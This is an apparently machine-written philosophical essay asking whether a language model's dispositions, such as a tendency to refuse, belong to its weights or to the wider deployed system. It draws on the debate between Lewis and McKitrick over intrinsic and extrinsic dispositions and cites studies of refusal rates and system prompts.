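# Intrinsic and Extrinsic Dispositions of Trained Language Models

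## Dispositions, weights and the parts that run them

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, is disposed to break if something strikes it, even if nothing ever does. People who build, test and regulate large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often ascribe dispositions to them. They say that one model tends to refuse requests, or that another flatters its users or rambles. Training a model produces a file of numbers, called the model's weights. Users interact with these weights together with a good deal of other software, much of which also affects the replies. A tendency to refuse might therefore be intrinsic, belonging to the weights by themselves, or extrinsic, depending on what surrounds them.

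Suppose two companies download the same weights file and each builds a chat service on it without changing the weights. A user who has lost her key asks both services how to pick the lock on her own front door. One explains how, and the other declines and recommends a locksmith. These responses alone don't settle which service shows what the model is disposed to do. Every service needs some software to run the model, so the one with less software doesn't necessarily give a truer view of it.

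The conditions in this case are ordinary. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publicly releases the weights of its models, and Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers that offered its V3 and R1 models in the last quarter of 2025. Providers differ in their safety software and numerical precision, among other things. The team did not verify that every provider ran identical weights, so the count shows that such cases could arise at many providers but doesn't measure how often they do. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, isolated the effect of the system prompt, which is standing text that a developer or operator places before the user's messages. They gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. The models refused 20.8 percent of the time under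 prompts that prioritized refusal and 15.5 percent under the other kinds.

Often the weights and the surrounding system both contribute to a model's behavior. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how filters on DeepSeek's servers monitor the official R1 app and interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Running the downloaded weights at home avoids those filters, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. *R1dacted* (2025) tested V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts prone to censorship in R1. V3 gave censored responses to about 13 percent of them, and only 48 of those responses were outright refusals. This difference between the models points to an effect of R1's own training. A user who gets a refusal in the app cannot tell from it whether the filters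 or the weights produced it.

### What a disposition is

McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, defines the basic terms using the example of a fragile glass. Fragility is the disposition, and shattering is its manifestation, the behavior in which the disposition shows itself. The stimulus conditions are those in which one expects the manifestation, here a blow. The causal basis is the property of the glass that, together with the blow, causes the shattering, presumably something about how its atoms are held together.

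Every disposition also has an associated conditional, such as that a fragile glass would break if someone struck it. Many philosophers once held that a thing is disposed to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if it would give *r* were it to undergo *s*. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Martin's counterexample is a fink, something that would remove or add a disposition at the moment of the test. For example, a fast circuit breaker can cut the current in a live wire before much has flowed into a conductor that touches it. The wire is disposed to give a dangerous shock until the moment of contact, but it is false that it would give one if touched. A mask instead blocks the response without removing the disposition, as when packing material stops a glass from breaking but leaves it just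 as fragile. The conditional is still a fair guide in most cases, and a tester has little else to go on, but a thing may have a disposition even if it doesn't give the response when tested.

A second difficulty is that everyday words for dispositions leave out the details. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts "fragile", which names neither a stimulus nor a manifestation, with "disposed to break in response to being struck", which names both. "Inclined to refuse" is as vague as "fragile". It might mean that a model refuses dangerous requests and grants harmless ones, or that it refuses a lot of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth separate the two with a method from the psychology of perception. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the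 standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

measures how well refusals track the difference between unsafe and safe requests, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

measures reluctance to refuse at all, so that a lower *c* means a readier refuser. Under prompts that favored refusing, *c* averaged 0.302, against 0.553 under prompts that favored answering, and all 13 models moved in that direction. The effect on d′ was smaller and less consistent.

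The choice of model mattered more than the system prompt for both measures, d′ and *c*. Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a factor accounts for, was 0.914 for the model and 0.080 for the kind of prompt on d′, and 0.942 and 0.286 on *c*. Not all of this effect can be credited to the weights, because changing the model normally also changes the tokenizer, the code and the message format. The evidence is also more limited for the three strongest models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each. An AI judge labeled the replies, and one human rater who checked 105 replies from those three models agreed with the final labels on 69 percent.

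Chance also affects how a language model replies. The same service may refuse the lock question on Monday and answer it on Tuesday, though nothing has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson that covers such cases: the causal basis of a probabilistic disposition is enough, given the stimulus, for the relevant *chance* of the manifestation. A model may then be disposed to refuse the lock question nine times in ten, and a single reply is weak evidence for or against that disposition.

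### Intrinsic and extrinsic

A thing's intrinsic properties depend only on the thing itself, while its extrinsic properties depend on how it interacts with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) gives mass as an example of an intrinsic property and weight, in the sense of the pull of gravity, as an example of an extrinsic one. A glass taken to the Moon keeps its mass but loses most of its weight.

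The distinction can be made more precise using duplicates, which are things exactly alike in themselves, whatever their surroundings. A disposition is intrinsic if all duplicates must share it when the laws of nature are the same, and extrinsic if duplicates can differ in it because their surroundings differ. The laws must be held fixed because, as an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* points out, a vase with the same structure might bounce gently off the floor in a world with other laws. Lewis held that all dispositions are intrinsic in this sense, but other philosophers disagree.

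Exact duplicates of weights are routine, since a good copy of a file matches the original bit for bit, whereas exact duplicates of a glass exist mostly in philosophers' examples. The two companies in the lock case hold duplicate weights. If a disposition to refuse that request is intrinsic to the weights, then either both files have it or neither does, and something else must explain why the services respond differently. One service may mask the disposition, or the two may present different stimuli, because the network receives a system prompt as well as the user's question. Alternatively, the disposition may belong to something larger than the file. Following the question from the keyboard to the reply helps show what that larger thing contains.

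### One message through a deployed system

A deployed system is the weights together with everything that runs them for a user. When the lock question arrives, the operator's software first assembles a text from the system prompt, what it has kept of the conversation, any documents it has looked up, and the question, in that order. A chat template adds fixed markers that show who is speaking. Some services also run a filter over the input and may stop before running the model. None of this is in the weights file. The system prompt is in the operator's configuration, and developers usually ship the template as a short text beside the weights. The weights do hold the effect of training on texts with such markers, which is why the model tends to produce text in an assistant's manner after the marker for the assistant's turn.

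The network works on numbers, so a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The list is stored separately from the weights, but the weights depend on it because they include a row of values for every number on the list. With a different list, the network would use the row trained for "lock" for an unrelated word.

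Only now do the weights come into play. The architecture code is the program that fixes which operations the computer performs with the weights, and in what order. It looks up the row for each token and passes the rows through a long series of layers, in which the values for one token mix with those for the tokens before it. The weights supply the numbers to multiply by. They do not supply the instruction to multiply. At the end the code has a score *zᵢ* for every token *i* on the list, and it turns the scores into probabilities:

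pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Sometimes one token has nearly all the probability. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) gave the words "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. At each step, the top-ranked token was the one that continues the first *Harry Potter* book, and it had a very high probability. For the lock question, the probabilities may be closer, for example between a token that begins an explanation and one that begins an apology.

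The model gives each possible next token a probability, and a sampling procedure uses these probabilities to pick one. The weights file doesn't include this procedure; whoever runs the model chooses it. Greedy sampling always takes the most probable token, while many services draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities or an adjusted version of them. Lemley and Cooper separate the model from the production of output at this step. In their account, the model defines a fixed distribution, and variation between runs comes from how the procedure uses it. They add that numerical precision and hardware can shift the distribution slightly.

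The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, over and over, until it picks a token that marks the end. So a reply *y* of *n* tokens to an assembled text *x* has the probability

P(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where *q* is the network's distribution after the sampling procedure has adjusted it. The chance of a refusal is the sum of P(y | x) over every reply that counts as a refusal. Written out like this, a tendency to refuse has contributions from all over the system. The operator's template and system prompt make up much of *x*. The tokenizer determines the units in which *x* and *y* come. The weights, the code and the sampling procedure jointly produce *q*. And a human or a grading program has to decide which replies are refusals.

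Some of the network's output is meant for the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a working loop. If the network produces a request for a web search in an agreed format, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the network then continues generating. The weights hold a learned tendency to produce such requests, while the search engine and its results lie outside them. Memory can also be inside or outside the weights. Lin distinguishes the information that training left in the weights, the text currently before the network, and the logs, profiles and databases that a product keeps and may copy back into that text. A chatbot that uses a name the user gave last month is almost certainly getting it from a database.

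Tools can greatly increase what a system can do. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connects the language model Codex to online genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Those models did not include Codex without its tools, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the harness.

Finally, an output filter may check the text and replace it, as in the R1 app. Whether the filter masks a disposition depends on what counts as the disposition's manifestation. If the disposition is to *produce* an answer about Tiananmen, and the network has produced one, then the disposition has already manifested and the filter doesn't mask it. If the disposition is to *deliver* an answer to the user, the filter masks it, as packing material masks a glass's fragility.

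### Three possible bearers

The bearer of a disposition is the thing that has it. When a language model is running, at least three things could be the bearer, each inside the next.

The smallest candidate is the weights file. Its inactivity on a disk doesn't by itself rule out its having dispositions, since a glass is fragile even while it sits in a cupboard. The difficulty is with the stimulus, because the lock question has no effect on the file until some program treats the file's numbers as the weights of a particular network. Any disposition of the file must therefore include the right program among its stimulus conditions.

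The second candidate is the weights file together with its architecture code. It takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every possible next token, so it has a definite response to a definite stimulus. It cannot write sentences without a sampling procedure. The word "model" can refer to either this candidate or the first. Lemley and Cooper describe a trained model as a fixed set of weights, and a few pages later as something that defines a probability distribution. This ambiguity is harmless in ordinary use, but it matters when someone asks whether a disposition would survive a change of code.

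The deployed system is the largest of the three and the one that people use. Li and colleagues propose that engineers treat each hosted version of a model as a distinct "service object", defined by its model variant and provider, several features of the service such as the length of text it accepts, and the time of measurement. Time belongs in the definition because operators can change a service without changing its name. A 2026 post, *the name is not the model*, reports the results of sending the same 100 harmful requests to a single dated version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on five occasions over twelve days, through a service that routes requests to different hosts. The system accepted 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19 percent of the requests. The later figures rest on one randomly sampled response per request, and outsiders could not see whether the weights, a hidden prompt or something else had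 changed. Whatever the cause, a claim about a deployed system's dispositions should include the date of measurement.

It sometimes matters which candidate we say has the disposition. Lewis discusses a similar choice. When he looks at a certain disc, he has a sensation of yellow. We can say that the disc is disposed to cause the sensation, that he is disposed to have it, or that the two-part system of man and disc is disposed to produce it when its parts come together. He thinks any of these will do in a straightforward case. But if the meeting would alter him and not the disc, only his disposition is finkish, and the parts need separate descriptions. The lock case also needs separate descriptions, because one part stays the same across the two services while the others vary.

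The choice of bearer also determines what counts as intrinsic. A system prompt is outside the weights, so a disposition that depends on one particular system prompt is extrinsic to the weights, if they have it at all. But the prompt is part of the deployed system and of every duplicate of that system, so the disposition may well be intrinsic to the system. Two people can therefore agree on all the facts about the locksmith reply and still disagree over whether the refusal is "in the AI", because they have different bearers in mind.

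Philosophers who ask about AI minds have proposed further candidates. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways to draw the boundary of an AI self. Besides the weights and the surrounding system, they include the single running instance, the collective, the lineage and the character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers personas, understood as coherent sets of dispositions switched on by certain patterns of activity inside the network. In one version, the candidate is a persona within a single conversation. David Chalmers has remarked that such entities would be less persistent than instances of a model but more psychologically unified. These proposals mostly concern what would have beliefs or interests, if anything here does. It is also odd to say that a persona has the disposition to refuse, since on this account the persona partly consists of dispositions like that one.

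### Why people identify the AI with its weights

A common view is that the weights alone are the AI, and the rest is equipment for running it. The strongest reason for this view is that, by changing the weights, training turns a useless network into one that can explain a lock. Training changes a model's manners in the same way. Lin stresses that the later rounds of training, in which developers reward replies that people prefer, adjust the same numbers that hold the model's skills rather than adding a filter to a neutral core. Independent groups have also retrained or edited R1's published weights and reported fewer political refusals, with most of its other abilities intact. Such changes make it natural to look for a model's character in its weights.

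Weights are also like an object that a person could own. A company can copy them to a thousand machines and have the same model on each. It releases them when it publishes an open-weight model, guards them against theft, and takes them out of service when it retires a model. By contrast, a company may change a system prompt without announcing a new AI.

Courts have also begun to treat the weights as a separate object. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, whereas an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. Lemley and Cooper explain that if the weights contain a copy, downloading them makes another, even if the model never produces an infringing line. Yet they expect American courts to decide what is in the weights by asking how easily someone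 can extract the work, and extracting it requires running the model.

Anyone who identifies the AI with its weights must say that the two services in the lock case contain the same AI, with the same intrinsic dispositions, and that it refuses in one setting and explains in the other. On this view, a chatbot's familiar voice also depends partly on the setting. Lin attributes much of that voice to cautious system prompts and to sampling settings that favor predictable words, and counts neither as intrinsic to the model.

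## Whether any disposition can be extrinsic

Philosophers disagree about whether any dispositions are extrinsic. For decades, many assumed that none were. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions, by Sungho Choi and Michael Fara, lists David Armstrong, J. L. Mackie and Alexander Bird among those who accepted that every disposition is intrinsic to its bearer. Mark Johnston also accepted this in *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992), as did David Lewis in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) and George Molnar in *Are Dispositions Reducible?* (1999).

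Jennifer McKitrick argued in *A Case for Extrinsic Dispositions* (2003) that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that an object can lose them without itself changing. A key, for instance, can lose its power to open a door when someone changes the lock. Fragility makes it easy to think that all dispositions are intrinsic, because a fragile glass is fragile wherever it is, and anyone who wants to make it less fragile has to change the glass.

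### The sorcerer and the glass

Lewis holds that duplicates, including merely possible ones, are disposed alike if they are subject to the same laws of nature. He insists on the condition about laws but notes that it is controversial. Some philosophers think that a property such as negative charge consists in the powers it gives to its bearers. If so, nothing could have the charge and lack the powers, and there is no need to hold the laws fixed separately. But if the laws could have been different while the properties stayed the same, then even fragility depends on something besides the glass, and calling it intrinsic is already slightly inaccurate. The dispute over extrinsic dispositions is about ordinary surroundings, such as locks, clouds and air defenses, and not about the laws.

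Lewis needed the principle to refute the simple conditional analysis. Finks seem to be counterexamples to this analysis, but its defenders can reply that a thing that would lose its fragility when touched differs from an ordinary fragile glass. It has a further disposition to toughen under a blow, so taken as a whole it isn't disposed to break. Lewis therefore imagines a case in which the protection comes entirely from outside. A sorcerer takes a liking to one glass from a production line. He only watches it, but if anyone strikes it, he will cast a spell that toughens it before it can break. The other glasses from the line are its duplicates, and nobody guards them.

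Four claims now conflict:

1. A thing is disposed to break under a blow if and only if it would break if someone struck it.
2. Duplicates under the same laws are disposed alike.
3. An unguarded glass from the line is disposed to break under a blow.
4. The guarded glass would not break if someone struck it.

Claims 2 and 3 imply that the guarded glass is disposed to break under a blow, but claims 1 and 4 imply that it isn't. Hardly anyone would deny 3 or 4, so we must reject either the simple analysis or the principle about duplicates, and Lewis rejects the analysis. He also uses the principle against the reply about a further disposition. The unguarded glasses have no disposition to toughen, so the guarded glass has none either, and the protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer.

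The story shows that the analysis and the principle can't both be true, but not which of them is false. Someone who prefers the analysis can say that the guarded glass is no longer disposed to break under a blow, though it is still disposed to break under a blow with no sorcerer about. Choi and Lars Gundersen have both defended the analysis in this way. Choi (2006), in *The simple vs. reformed conditional analysis of dispositions*, adds that Lewis is badly placed to object, since Lewis protects his own replacement for the analysis by adjusting the stimulus and the manifestation in similar ways. Lewis admits that he is relying on an assumption. He says that both ideas are plausible, but that he finds the simple analysis clearly less compelling. So the story isn't evidence that dispositions are intrinsic, because it refutes the simple analysis only for people who already think that they are,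 or at least that the glass's disposition is.

Johnston comes closer to giving a reason. In one of his cases, an angel has decided to shatter a gold chalice if anyone drops it. The chalice would shatter if dropped, but it isn't fragile, because the cause of the shattering would lie outside it. Similarly, he defines a thing as having a disposition when, interference aside, its intrinsic features would cause the manifestation in the right circumstances. He leaves room for "bare" dispositions that rest on no such features. He also rightly calls the whole notion of a disposition "somewhat stipulative", and a stipulation can't settle whether some dispositions depend on more than the features of their bearers. The chalice case does make it plausible that nothing can become *fragile* just by being near an angel.

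### Lewis's reformed analysis

Lewis replaces the simple analysis with a longer one that refers to the disposition's causal basis. A thing *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if *x* has at *t* some intrinsic property *B* that meets the following condition. If *x* underwent *s* at *t* and kept *B* until some later time *t′*, then *s* and *x*'s having *B* would together be an "*x*-complete" cause of *x*'s giving *r*, meaning a cause that leaves out no contributing property intrinsic to *x*.

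The supposition that *x* keeps *B* lets the analysis count the glass guarded by the sorcerer as fragile. If someone struck the glass and its atomic structure stayed in place long enough, the blow and the structure would break it. *B* has to be a cause, so irrelevant properties such as the color of the glass don't qualify. The cause also has to be complete, so a glass isn't fragile if it has only half of what it needs to break and would acquire the other half when struck.

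The requirement that *B* be intrinsic comes from the principle about duplicates. Lewis also supports it with the case of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist whose very big brother will hurt anyone who bothers him. If extrinsic properties could be causal bases, having such a brother would be the basis of a disposition of Willie's. Lewis thinks this is plainly wrong, because the disposition that protects Willie is his brother's. He acknowledges that his rule may have surprising consequences. If negative charge turned out to involve the state of a surrounding aether, the rule would imply that electrons are not disposed to repel one another. He would rather accept that result than attribute the brother's disposition to Willie.

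Lewis's example of Willie gives less support than it seems to for the view that all dispositions are intrinsic. The disposition to hit people who bother Willie is certainly his brother's. But Lewis also says that Willie is a dangerous man to mess with, which is a useful thing for a stranger to know about Willie. We can treat this danger as an extrinsic disposition of Willie's, whose manifestation is that the person who bothers him comes to grief, without saying that Willie tends to hit people.

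The reformed analysis also doesn't guarantee the principle it is meant to respect. Even with an intrinsic basis, duplicates can be disposed differently, because what an intrinsic property would cause can depend on the surroundings. In one of Lewis's own examples, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears apart any dish he hears. Lewis writes that when this man is within earshot, such dishes are disposed to end up broken if struck. The basis is intrinsic, since it is whatever makes the dish sound as it does. But a duplicate dish in an empty house would survive the blow. Lewis doubts that either dish is *fragile*, because fragility may require a more direct way of breaking. Still, by his analysis the two dishes differ in a disposition because only one is within the man's earshot.

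Contessa (2012), in *Do Extrinsic Dispositions Need Extrinsic Causal Bases?*, distinguishes the claim that all dispositions are intrinsic from the claim that all their causal bases are. He argues that extrinsic dispositions are counterexamples to the first claim but not necessarily to the second, since an extrinsic disposition need not have any extrinsic property in its causal basis. Lewis could therefore have been right that all causal bases are intrinsic even if he was wrong that all dispositions are.

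### McKitrick's examples

McKitrick names four marks by which we can recognize a disposition. It has a characteristic manifestation, and certain stimulus conditions would typically bring that manifestation about. A counterfactual about what would happen under those conditions is typically true of the things that have the disposition. Finally, an overtly dispositional phrase, such as "the power to open the door", names it. McKitrick writes that a property with enough of these marks is probably a disposition, a passage Park (2017) quotes in *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* before attacking it. None of the marks concerns whether the property is intrinsic. McKitrick tests for that separately by asking whether a perfect duplicate could lack the property. A thing can be its own duplicate at a later time if nothing in it has changed.

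Her first example, a key's power to open a door, comes from an argument that Bucknell's doctoral thesis *Dispositions* (2015) traces to Robert Boyle in 1666. Sydney Shoemaker revived the argument in 1980 with the key to his own front door. Suppose the key lies in a drawer all day and a locksmith fits a new lock at noon. At eleven the key has the power to open the door, and this power has all four marks. Its manifestation is the door opening, and its stimulus is someone putting the key in the lock and turning it. If anyone did so, the door would open. The phrase "the power to open the door" names it. At one o'clock the key is a perfect duplicate of the key at eleven, since nothing has happened to it, but if someone tried it now, the door would stay shut. The key has lost the power because something else changed, so the power is extrinsic.

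Weight, an example McKitrick borrows from Stephen Yablo, is similar. An object of a certain weight is disposed to push a scale to a certain reading, and it loses this disposition on the Moon. Water has the power to dissolve the contents of a particular pocket if the pocket holds a sugar lump, and it loses that power when the owner swaps the sugar for a coin.

Vulnerability is a stronger example because it is an ordinary word and doesn't refer to a particular door or pocket. On McKitrick's account, to be vulnerable is to be disposed to suffer harm as a result of an attack. Suppose enemy bombers could destroy a city, and its government then builds a defense system well outside the city that shoots down every hostile plane that approaches. Nothing inside the city has changed, so it is a duplicate of the city as it was before, but it would no longer suffer harm if an enemy attacked. Since the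 city has stopped being vulnerable without any intrinsic change, vulnerability is extrinsic.

Much depends on what counts as an attack. If an attack begins when the bombers take off, the counterfactual is true before the defense system exists and false afterwards, as McKitrick's argument requires. If an attack means bombs exploding in the streets, the city would suffer harm whatever stands outside it, and that disposition looks intrinsic. The city really has both dispositions, but people who call a city vulnerable usually have the bombers in mind. A government pays for air defenses to make its cities less vulnerable, and it would be strange to say that they are exactly as vulnerable as before. We use "fragile" differently. We pack a glass because it is fragile, and we still call it fragile once it is packed.

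Visibility is more like vulnerability. A thing is visible if a suitable observer who looked at it would see it. Saturn is visible on a clear night, but clouds can make it invisible from an observatory without changing the planet itself. McKitrick's final example is recognizability. Bill Clinton would stop being recognizable if everyone forgot his face.

### Three objections to the examples

One of the three objections McKitrick considers is that her phrases mention outside objects only to pick out intrinsic properties. For example, "the height of the tallest player on the team" picks out a height that a person can have whether or not there is a team. Molnar argued the same about Shoemaker's key. He held that if "disposed to open Shoemaker's front door" expresses any property, it expresses the disposition to open locks of a certain type, which the key still has at one o'clock. Shoemaker himself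 held that the phrase expresses no genuine property.

McKitrick replies that we can use the phrase in two ways. It can be a rigid designator, meaning a fixed label for whichever power opens the door today, which still names that power after the lock changes. Used this way, the phrase names an intrinsic power, as Molnar says. But it can also mean the power to open that door, whatever lock the door has, and the key loses that power at noon. McKitrick concludes that the key has two powers, one intrinsic and one extrinsic.

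Bucknell objects that two ways of designating a power don't make two powers. This is right as a general rule. For example, "the morning star" and "the evening star" both designate Venus. But at one o'clock the key has only one of the two candidate powers, since it can still open locks of the old type but cannot open the door. Similarly, a coat in this year's fashionable color keeps its color next year but goes out of fashion, so being fashionable is not the same as having that color. Bucknell could answer that the coat's only property is its color and that talk of fashion is about the people who buy coats. The disagreement would then be over which descriptions correspond to properties. In any case, the objection has little force against vulnerability or visibility, the examples that Choi and Fara, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cite as the reason it is hard to dismiss extrinsic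 dispositions as spurious.

A more general objection is that each of McKitrick's supposed extrinsic dispositions is just an intrinsic disposition plus some facts about the surroundings. The key is intrinsically disposed to open locks of the old type, the city to suffer harm from an attack that nothing intercepts, and the object on the Moon to push a scale to the old reading in gravity as strong as the Earth's. Bucknell argues, drawing on Molnar, that even if there are extrinsic dispositions, they reduce to intrinsic properties of their bearers.

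McKitrick can accept that the underlying dispositions exist. Her argument requires only that the defended city has lost a disposition, and it has, whatever others it keeps. The key's intrinsic properties are the same at eleven and at one, so the reduction can't rest on the bearer alone either and would have to include the lock.

Underlying dispositions are also suspiciously easy to find. Whenever duplicates would behave differently because their surroundings differ, we can include the surroundings in the stimulus conditions, and the duplicates will then have the same disposition. This works even for Johnston's chalice. Every gold chalice is disposed to shatter if someone drops it near an angel who is determined to shatter it, but we learn little about gold from that. The longer description also doesn't answer every question that the shorter one does. The people in the city may be quite sure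 that an unintercepted attack would harm it and still want to know whether it is vulnerable tonight.

The remaining objection is that only natural properties can be dispositions, and that the power to open Shoemaker's door isn't natural. Philosophers often distinguish natural properties, such as mass, which mark a real likeness among the things that have them, from properties that merely correspond to some description, such as being within a mile of a bakery. But fragility may not meet this standard either. Some things are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. A house of cards is fragile too, and it has little in common with a wine glass except that both are easily ruined. A rule strict enough to exclude vulnerability would probably also exclude fragility, the standard example of a disposition.

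McKitrick's own conception is less strict. In the 2003 paper she treats having a disposition as the same thing as being prone to act in a certain way, and in her later book *Dispositional Pluralism* (2018) she accepts both natural and non-natural dispositions. In *Dispositions and Powers*, Friend and Kimpton-Nye (2023) use "dispositions" for the relatively uncontroversial properties that objects have when they are disposed in certain ways, and "powers" for properties that philosophers posit to explain such behavior. In these terms, the defended city has lost a disposition, but it remains open whether it has also lost a power.

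It isn't obvious that even powers are all intrinsic. Wolfgang Schwarz, in a 2020 blog post, imagines a rock with a fundamental disposition to smash a glass, and a glass with a fundamental disposition to survive the blow. The two can't exist together, because the rock's disposition implies that the glass would smash and the glass's disposition implies that it would not. Whether the rock can have its disposition thus depends on what the glass is like, which Schwarz thinks makes such dispositions look extrinsic.

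### Park's criticism

Park rejects McKitrick's examples and proposes his own definition, on which a thing has a disposition exactly when there is a true counterfactual about how it would interact with another thing in given circumstances. For Park, an interaction changes both objects. When a hammer breaks a glass, for example, the hammer gets a few tiny scratches. He argues that Ockham's razor, the rule against positing more than an explanation needs, favors this definition because it makes extrinsic dispositions unnecessary.

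On this definition, he says, the key keeps its power to open the door after the locksmith's visit, because it would open the door if someone put the old lock back. The counterfactual is true. But if that is enough, every key has the power to open every ordinary door, because someone could fit the door with a lock that matches the key. Having the power would then no longer distinguish the key that fits a door from the keys that don't. If the power is intrinsic, Park can't avoid this result by counting only the old lock on the grounds that this key once opened this door. A copy of the key, cut yesterday in another country, has no history with the door, yet as a duplicate it must share all the key's intrinsic dispositions.

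Park gets this result by adding a step to the stimulus. The disputed power was the power to open the door when someone turns the key in its lock, but his counterfactual is about what would happen if someone first replaced the lock and then turned the key. The key does have that disposition, and it may well be intrinsic, but it is the underlying disposition again, and McKitrick need not deny it.

Park's treatment of the city has the same problem. He argues that the defended city is still vulnerable because it *would be* vulnerable if someone destroyed the defense system. The same reasoning would imply that a sober man is drunk because he would be drunk if he drank a bottle of whisky. Park also compares the city's vulnerability to the fragility of a glass, arguing that both are determined by how the thing is built. That is a fair account of what bombs would do after they landed, but whether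 any would land depends on the defenses.

Park also accuses McKitrick of contradicting herself. She agrees with Armstrong that a brittle glass may never break, so he thinks she should allow that the key has a power it can't currently show. But McKitrick can treat the two cases differently, because a glass that nobody strikes would still break if somebody struck it, whereas after noon the key would fail even if somebody tried it.

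Park instead denies that visibility is a disposition. His definition requires an interaction, and he argues that Saturn and an astronomer looking at it don't interact, because Saturn doesn't change. But a canary doesn't change when someone looks at it either, and Johnston defends the view, which many readers find in Locke, that canary yellow is a disposition to look canary yellow to suitable observers. If Park's definition is right, one of the main theories of color is false merely because looking at things doesn't change them.

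The appeal to Ockham's razor depends on the claim that McKitrick herself regards extrinsic dispositions as causally inert, since positing something that causes nothing explains nothing. But the passage Park quotes doesn't support that claim. In it, McKitrick notes that some philosophers think a disposition can have effects because it is identical to an intrinsic property of its bearer, and that this argument is unavailable if the disposition is extrinsic. This rules out one argument for the causal efficacy of extrinsic dispositions but leaves open whether there are others. McKitrick (2005) later concluded, in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, that dispositions are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. In her 2018 book, she holds that only some are.

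An extrinsic power can have counterfactual dependence, one of the characteristics of causal relevance that McKitrick examines. Suppose the key opens the door at eleven. If the locksmith had come early, the key would have lacked the power to open the door, which would have stayed shut.

The power may seem to contribute nothing, since the key's shape, the lock and the turn of a hand seem to explain the opening by themselves. But the same worry applies to intrinsic dispositions. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that a disposition is distinct from its causal basis and that the basis leaves the disposition no causal role. Anyone who accepts their argument has to say that fragility is inert too, so inertness can't be a reason to accept fragility as a disposition but reject vulnerability.

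This dispute stems from a disagreement about what a disposition is. Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis. If he was right, the key's power to open the door is its shape, or something close to it, and the key keeps its shape when the lock changes. No disposition with an intrinsic basis could then be extrinsic. Prior and her colleagues took a disposition to be the property of having some causal basis or other. On their account, the key can gain or lose the power without changing shape, because the lock determines whether that shape is a basis for opening this door. Lewis tried to stay neutral but wrote that, if forced to choose, he would side with Prior, whose account makes his own principle about duplicates harder to defend.

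Park's last argument concerns a universe that contains nothing except a piece of glass. He says that the glass is surely fragile, and that McKitrick must deny this because in that universe there are no circumstances in which it could break. But McKitrick can accept that the glass is fragile, because her marks call for circumstances that *would* typically bring about the manifestation and, as Park reports, she holds that the manifestation need not occur. The example is more useful for comparing dispositions. A glass alone in the universe still seems fragile, but it is much less clear that a solitary key has the power to open Shoemaker's front door, or that a solitary city is vulnerable.

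### The sorcerer without the general principle

Choi and Fara agree with McKitrick. In the 2018 revision of their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, they treat the thesis that all dispositions are intrinsic as false, although Choi had accepted it in a 2005 paper. Bucknell and Park disagree, but the defended city is hard to explain away, and Park's attempt to do so fails.

If not all dispositions are intrinsic, Lewis's argument about the sorcerer loses a premise. Choi has argued that it therefore fails to support the case against the simple analysis. That may not follow, because Lewis needs only the narrower claim that the disposition to break when struck is intrinsic, and the examples of the key and the city are not evidence against that claim.

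The narrower claim has some independent support. Handfield, in *Unfinkable dispositions*, adapts a suggestion of Choi's and argues that dispositions are not susceptible to finks inside their own bearers. If a glass had a built-in mechanism that toughened it at the first touch, it would not be fragile. Yet many people would still call a glass fragile if a sorcerer across the room were protecting it. If both judgments are correct, whether a glass is fragile depends partly on whether its protection is inside or outside it, as one would expect if fragility is intrinsic. Lewis could not have argued this way, because he thought that a glass with the built-in mechanism might be disposed both to break and not to break when struck.

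Handfield's claim has several critics, and Johnston describes a case that is difficult for it. Rhodopsin, a pigment in the retina, is crimson in near darkness, but light bleaches it first to yellow and then to transparency. If being crimson is a disposition to look crimson in good light, then rhodopsin has that disposition, but its own chemistry would remove it when the light was turned on. Choi and Gundersen can answer the glass example by agreeing that the guarded glass is fragile, if "fragile" means disposed to break under a blow when nothing interferes, while denying that it is disposed to break under a blow with the sorcerer watching.

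## How to test whether a disposition belongs to the weights

Philosophers usually test whether a disposition is intrinsic by imagining a duplicate in different surroundings. On Choi's account, as Handfield describes it, people who ascribe a disposition to a thing are guided by whether it would give the response if it underwent the stimulus, and whether it is clear enough that some duplicate of it, under the same laws of nature, has the disposition. The question about duplicates has to stay a thought experiment for a glass, but anyone who has a model's weights can test it by running exact copies in different surroundings and comparing what they do.

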